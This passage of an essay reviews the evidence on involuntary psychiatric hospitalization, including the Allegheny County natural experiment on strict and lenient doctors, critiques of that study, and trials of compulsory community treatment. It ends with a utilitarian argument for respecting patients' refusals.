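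*Beyond risk* cites an analysis of worldwide data in which the suicide rate in the first three months after leaving a psychiatric hospital was about 100 times the global average, and about 200 times for people admitted because of suicidal thoughts or attempts. One would expect these people to be in most danger anyway, so the figures alone don't show how treatment affected their risk. *Suicide after involuntary psychiatric care*, a Swedish national study, reports that most earlier research found a higher risk of suicide after involuntary care, while a few studies found a lower risk or no difference. Most of that research had small samples, no comparison group or a biased selection of patients.

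Researchers can adjust for age, diagnosis and other recorded facts, but not for a doctor's unrecorded reasons for admitting one patient and sending another home. A randomized trial would avoid this problem, but few people would be willing to decide at random whether a possibly suicidal patient goes home. *Taking an Evidence-Based Approach to Involuntary Psychiatric Hospitalization* discusses the ethical and practical obstacles and calls for systematic data collection.

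### Strict and lenient doctors in Pittsburgh

*A Danger to Self and Others* (Emanuel, Welle and Bolotnyy, 2025) uses a natural experiment close to random assignment in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh. When a relative, doctor or police officer reports that someone is dangerous because of mental illness, police can take that person to an emergency department, where one doctor decides whether to hold them for up to five days. A magistrate can extend the stay, but 63% of holds end within the five days.

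The law requires an evaluation within two hours of arrival, and whichever doctor is free takes the most urgent case on the list. Two similar people who arrive during the same shift may therefore see different doctors by chance. Their chance of being hospitalized depends partly on the doctor, since doctors near the lenient end of the range hospitalize 64% of the people they evaluate and doctors near the strict end hospitalize 93%.

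Imagine that a strict doctor and a lenient doctor each see a thousand people, and that luck alone decides who sees whom. The two groups should be about equally ill. The strict doctor hospitalizes 930 and the lenient doctor 640, a difference of 290. Suppose that three months later the strict doctor's group has had about three more deaths by suicide or overdose. The other 710 people in each group received the same decision they would have received from the other doctor, so the extra deaths must come from the 290 whose treatment depended on the doctor:

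effect of hospitalization = difference in deaths ÷ difference in hospitalizations ≈ 3 ÷ 290 ≈ 1%.

Emanuel and colleagues did a more elaborate version of this calculation. They used 16,630 evaluations by 424 doctors at 14 hospitals between June 2014 and the end of 2023, and compared each doctor only with others working at the same hospital at similar times. They left out anyone the county had evaluated before, because hospitals sometimes try to send a returning patient to the same doctor. They also left out people under 18 or over 64, whose families often have a say.

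The method measures the effect of hospitalization only on people whom some doctors would hospitalize and others would release. Emanuel and colleagues call these cases judgment calls and estimate that 43% of the people evaluated fall into this group. A person whom every doctor would hospitalize has the same outcome whichever doctor he sees, so he adds nothing to the difference between the groups.

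In cases that were judgment calls, hospitalization increased the risks that the law is meant to reduce. Within three months, it raised the probability of a violent crime charge from 3.3% to 5.9% and the probability of death by suicide or overdose from 1.1% to 2.1%. Over a full year, it raised the risk of death by about 2.4 percentage points. A simple comparison of hospitalized and released patients had shown no significant difference in either outcome.

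Part of the explanation may be that a hold disrupts people's lives. More than half of the people with employment records had worked in the year before the evaluation. Hospitalization cut earnings in the following quarter by $1,128, or about 19% of what employed patients had been earning, though the loss was concentrated among people whose stays the court extended. Among people who had not used a homeless shelter in the past year, shelter use rose by 1.5 percentage points in the first month. Hospitalized patients were no more likely than the others to attend outpatient care or fill antipsychotic prescriptions.

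Emanuel and colleagues found little support for the common theory that patients lose their tolerance for opioids in hospital and then overdose on their usual amount. The added deaths built up over several months instead of coming straight after release, and the increase was clear among people with no diagnosed drug problem.

These results are more directly relevant to the legal case for hospitalization, which rests on danger, than to its expected value, because Emanuel and colleagues did not measure how well people's lives went. If death scores 0, an extra 1% chance of it lowers a patient's expected score by less than one point on the scale used here. A stay that made the average patient's life several points better could still have a positive expected value for him. The lost earnings and shelter stays suggest that hospitalization did not have this benefit, but this evidence is not conclusive.

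### Criticisms and answers

The writer Freddie deBoer, who credits a psychiatric hospitalization with saving his life, called for the paper's retraction. In *The New York Fed's New Involuntary Commitment Paper is Methodologically Shaky*, he objects that 48% of the hospitalized patients had a serious mental illness, compared with 29% of the released ones, so the hospitalized patients may have done worse because they were more ill. This would be a strong objection to a direct comparison of the two groups, but Emanuel and colleagues avoided that comparison because the groups differ. They instead compared people seen by doctors who hospitalize more often with people seen by doctors who hospitalize less often.

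The method fails, however, if strict doctors tend to get sicker patients. deBoer suggests that this might happen if, for example, a triage nurse holds a grudge or a doctor times his lunch break to avoid certain patients. In Aftab's *Q&A with Pim Welle on the New York Fed Staff Report*, Welle, the chief data scientist at the county's human services department, replied that the claim concerns only first evaluations within a shift, and that he and his colleagues had tested it. Patients' characteristics, including their past emergency visits and the reason for the report, helped predict whether they went to hospital but not how strict their doctor was. This makes serious sorting unlikely, but it can't rule out sorting by something that nobody recorded, such as how agitated a person was on arrival.

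A harder objection is that doctors affect patients in other ways than by hospitalizing them. A lenient doctor might also listen well and arrange good follow-up care, and the people she released might do better for those reasons and not because they stayed out of hospital. Emanuel and colleagues point out that a different team treats patients on the ward, and that a strict doctor's hospitalized patients were no more likely than a lenient doctor's to have their stays extended. This answers the objection only for hospitalized patients. For released patients, the best evidence is that they did not use more outpatient care than hospitalized ones, at least among those with public insurance, whose records include outpatient care. Better referrals by lenient doctors therefore do not seem to explain the result, though a reassuring conversation might explain some of it.

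The calculation also assumes that a strict doctor would hospitalize everyone a lenient doctor would. deBoer doubts this, because one doctor may worry most about suicidal talk and another about aggression. Emanuel and colleagues found that doctors who hospitalized more of one kind of patient generally hospitalized more of the other kinds too. The results were similar when they measured each doctor's strictness separately for patients who had attempted suicide and patients who had not.

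deBoer's worry about rare outcomes has more force. About 7,150 of the people in the data were judgment calls. If doctors had released all of them, about 79 would have died by suicide or overdose within three months, and if doctors had hospitalized all of them, about 150 would have. The finding about deaths therefore depends on a few dozen cases over more than nine years. Welle replied that the results would not be statistically significant if the sample were too small. But when an outcome is rare, the estimates that reach significance tend to exaggerate the effect. There is better reason to believe that hospitalization raised the risk than that it doubled it.

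Small samples also make it harder to learn about particular groups. A commenter on *A Danger to Self and Others* (2025), a summary on the New York Fed's Liberty Street Economics blog, noted that hospitalization had no significant effect on violent crime charges among people the police had reported. Emanuel and colleagues replied that there were too few of these cases to be confident there was no effect. They also could not compare long and short stays properly, because the county's data do not include the day of release.

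According to Emanuel's CV, the paper had been submitted to the *American Economic Review* by November 2025. The version on the program for the American Economic Association's January 2026 conference session *Mental Health Care and Its Impacts* has the same main findings. Nobody seems to have repeated the study elsewhere yet. Welle hopes someone will, but few places keep the necessary records, and he says no other county in Pennsylvania has digital ones.

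Results could well differ elsewhere. Allegheny County's doctors hospitalize 78% of the people they evaluate, a high rate that may be partly due to a 2012 attack in which a man with a mental illness shot nine people at a Pittsburgh psychiatric hospital. Where doctors hospitalize fewer people, the patients whose cases are borderline are probably sicker and might gain more from a stay.

### Trials of compulsory treatment outside hospital

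Researchers have run randomized trials of compulsory treatment in the community, where a court or doctor orders a discharged patient to accept care. The largest, *Community Treatment Orders for Patients with Psychosis* (Burns, Rugkåsa et al., 2013), randomly assigned 336 patients leaving hospital in England to a community treatment order or to a much shorter period of supervised leave. The typical patient spent 183 days under compulsion in the first group and 8 in the second. Within a year, 36% of each group had been readmitted.

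Two American trials also found no significant overall difference between patients with and without a court order for outpatient treatment. Steadman, Gounis and colleagues (2001), in *Assessing the New York City Involuntary Outpatient Commitment Pilot Program*, offered improved services to 142 people and put about half of them under an order as well. Swartz, Swanson and colleagues (1999), in *Can Involuntary Outpatient Commitment Reduce Hospital Recidivism?*, studied 264 patients in North Carolina, but there patients who stayed under an order for six months or more had about 57% fewer readmissions than patients without one.

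Clinicians and judges, rather than chance, decided who stayed under an order for six months, and they may have renewed the orders of patients who were likely to do well with more care. The 57% that supporters of compulsory treatment often cite therefore has the same weakness as the comparison between hospitalized and released patients, even though it comes from a randomized trial.

These trials are the best evidence that compulsion itself, as distinct from the care that comes with it, does little to keep this kind of patient out of hospital. They are weaker evidence about patients who refuse everything, because participants had to agree to be in the research. The North Carolina researchers also kept patients with a recent history of serious violence under an order instead of randomizing them. An English community treatment order lets doctors recall a patient to hospital but doesn't let anyone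 inject him by force at home, so the English trial tested the threat of recall, not forced medication.

### Symptoms after admission and weight after forced feeding

The European project that asked patients whether their admission had been right also measured their symptoms. *Coerced Hospital Admission and Symptom Change* (Kallert, Katsakou et al., 2011) followed 2,326 involuntary patients and 764 voluntary patients who felt coerced, in 11 countries. On a scale where higher scores mean worse symptoms, the average score fell from 53 in the first week to 42 after one month and 38 after three. Kallert and colleagues call this improvement significant but limited.

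The figures show that patients usually improve after a coerced admission, so the claim that it typically leaves them more ill than they were in the first week is probably wrong. They don't show that coercion caused the improvement, because there was no comparison group of similar people whom doctors had sent home. Patients enter hospital at their worst, and many episodes of mania or psychosis would ease within three months anyway. About a third of the patients had also dropped out by the third month, and if they were doing badly, the average improvement is too high.

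*A systematic review of the frequency, duration, type and effect* (Clausen and Jones, 2014) covers 231 involuntary and 642 voluntary patients with anorexia, in eight groups. The involuntary patients tended to have more previous admissions and other psychiatric problems, but their weight at discharge did not differ significantly from that of the voluntary patients in any of the studies.

This is good evidence that a patient's weight can be restored even if she refuses treatment. It is weaker evidence that forced treatment works as well as voluntary treatment, because many of the clinics kept patients until they reached a target weight, which would make the two groups' weights similar at discharge. The involuntary patients usually stayed longer.

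Outcomes after discharge matter more, but only three of the studies followed patients that long. In a British study of adults by Ramsay and colleagues, 13% of the involuntary patients had died after an average of nearly six years, compared with 3% of the voluntary ones. In a British study of adolescents by Ayton and colleagues, the involuntary patients were doing better a year later, and none of them had died. Clausen and Jones suspect age explains the difference in deaths. The higher death rate among the involuntary adults may also reflect how ill they were, since 59% of them had harmed themselves, compared with 33% of the voluntary adults.

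A doctor whose patient refuses food most needs to know how she would do if he fed her by force and if he did not. None of these studies makes that comparison, and voluntary patients are a poor stand-in for patients who refuse treatment and don't get it. If she is close to starving to death, he can be fairly sure that feeding her will keep her alive this month, but he has much less evidence about whether she will be alive, or glad to be alive, in six years.

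### Why someone who cares only about outcomes might accept a rule

Emergency doctors in Allegheny County examine each person face to face and have strong reasons to prevent deaths. Yet for more than two in five of the people they evaluated, the decision depended on which doctor was free, and hospitalizing those people seems to have done harm on average. One doctor told Welle that he "rarely" felt certain of his decision at the end of an examination. Forty-six of the 424 doctors hospitalized everyone they evaluated.

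Experience may not make psychiatrists much better at predicting who will benefit. In *Identifying psychiatrist characteristics associated with likelihood of recommending involuntary hospitalization*, Lavie, Lee and Jacobson (2026) gave written cases to 246 American psychiatrists and trainees. Years of experience predicted neither how likely they were to hospitalize a patient nor how confident they were. Doctors also have little chance to learn from some of their mistakes. A doctor will probably hear about it if a man she releases kills someone, but if a man she hospitalizes loses his job and dies of an overdose weeks later, she may never find out or be blamed.

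A utilitarian can use these facts to argue for respecting refusals. Suppose the use of force harms a patient by 10 points, and a doctor overrides a refusal whenever she estimates that the patient will gain more than that from treatment. Her estimates are partly accurate and partly error. An unusually high estimate is usually high partly because of error in that direction, so the real gain is likely to be smaller than she thinks.

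To put numbers on this, suppose that treatment would on average make refusing patients 5 points worse off, before counting the harm of force, and that real differences between patients account for only half of the variation in her estimates. On standard statistical assumptions, the best guess at the real gain for a patient to whom she gives an estimate of x is

−5 + ½(x + 5).

| Doctor's estimate of the gain | Likely real gain | After subtracting 10 for force |
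|---|---|---|
| 15 | 5 | −5 |
| 25 | 10 | 0 |
| 60 | 27.5 | 17.5 |

A doctor who trusts her own estimates will treat the patient at 15, expecting to leave him 5 points better off, but he will probably end up 5 points worse off. If she sees four patients like him for every patient at 60, overriding all five refusals leaves the four a total of 20 points worse off and the fifth 17.5 points better off. She would do better to accept every refusal, even though she cares only about how her patients' lives go. This is Hare's reason for everyday rules, with the doctor's unreliability included in the calculation.

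The same table shows that with three patients at 15 for every patient at 60, overriding all the refusals would do slightly more good than harm. The best policy in either case is to override only when the estimate is above 25. Doctors' fallibility is therefore a reason to require a much larger expected benefit than they would naturally require. It supports an absolute rule against overriding refusals only if doctors cannot be trusted to keep to that higher standard. They might not keep to it, because each doctor would have to admit how unreliable her own estimates are, and the pressure on her is mostly to hospitalize.

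Rules can also target the doubtful cases. In North Carolina, two doctors must agree to a hold within 24 hours. If half of all doctors would hospitalize a certain man, he has a 50% chance of confinement when one doctor decides, and a 25% chance when two doctors decide independently and both must agree. A man whom every doctor would hospitalize will be confined under either system. If the Allegheny County results are right and apply more widely, requiring a second opinion would prevent many harmful hospitalizations, and a utilitarian may prefer it to a rule that releases everyone who refuses.

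### Marginal cases and clear ones

The harm in Allegheny County fell on patients whose cases were borderline. DeBoer fears that headlines like that of the psychiatrist Awais Aftab's *Groundbreaking Analysis Upends Our Understanding of Psychiatric Holds*, in Psychiatry Margins, will persuade people to oppose all involuntary treatment. The researchers don't want that either. Welle told MindSite News for *In Pittsburgh, Involuntary Psych Hospitalizations Do More Harm Than Good* (2025) that abolishing the county's system would be a "tragic conclusion" to draw from the work. He wants fewer holds in borderline cases.

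There is some evidence that patients in more immediate danger do benefit. *Suicide Risk Following Psychiatric Hospitalization* describes an analysis of American veterans' health records. Hospitalization was associated with a lower risk of another suicide attempt over the following year among patients who had attempted suicide within the past day, but not among those who had only thought about suicide or had attempted it two to seven days earlier. The analysis covered both voluntary and involuntary hospitalization, and it could adjust only for factors in the records. But the results fit the idea that hospitalization helps people in acute danger and does little for others.

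The Allegheny County method cannot test this idea. If every doctor would hospitalize a certain kind of patient, there are no similar patients who went home to compare him with. The results therefore don't show whether holds help or harm the clearest cases. They also don't show what a consent rule would do, because the doctors were judging danger, not capacity, and the data do not separate people who had the capacity to refuse from people who did not.

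If doctors had evaluated the woman entering mania for a hold during an earlier episode, she would not have been in the data. Her own history is probably a better guide than any average. If treatment ended her last two manias within weeks and she went back to work, her doctors have good reason to expect the same result. If she came out of hospital both times frightened and in debt, and stopped seeing her psychiatrist, they should expect much less from a third admission, however sure they are that she is ill.
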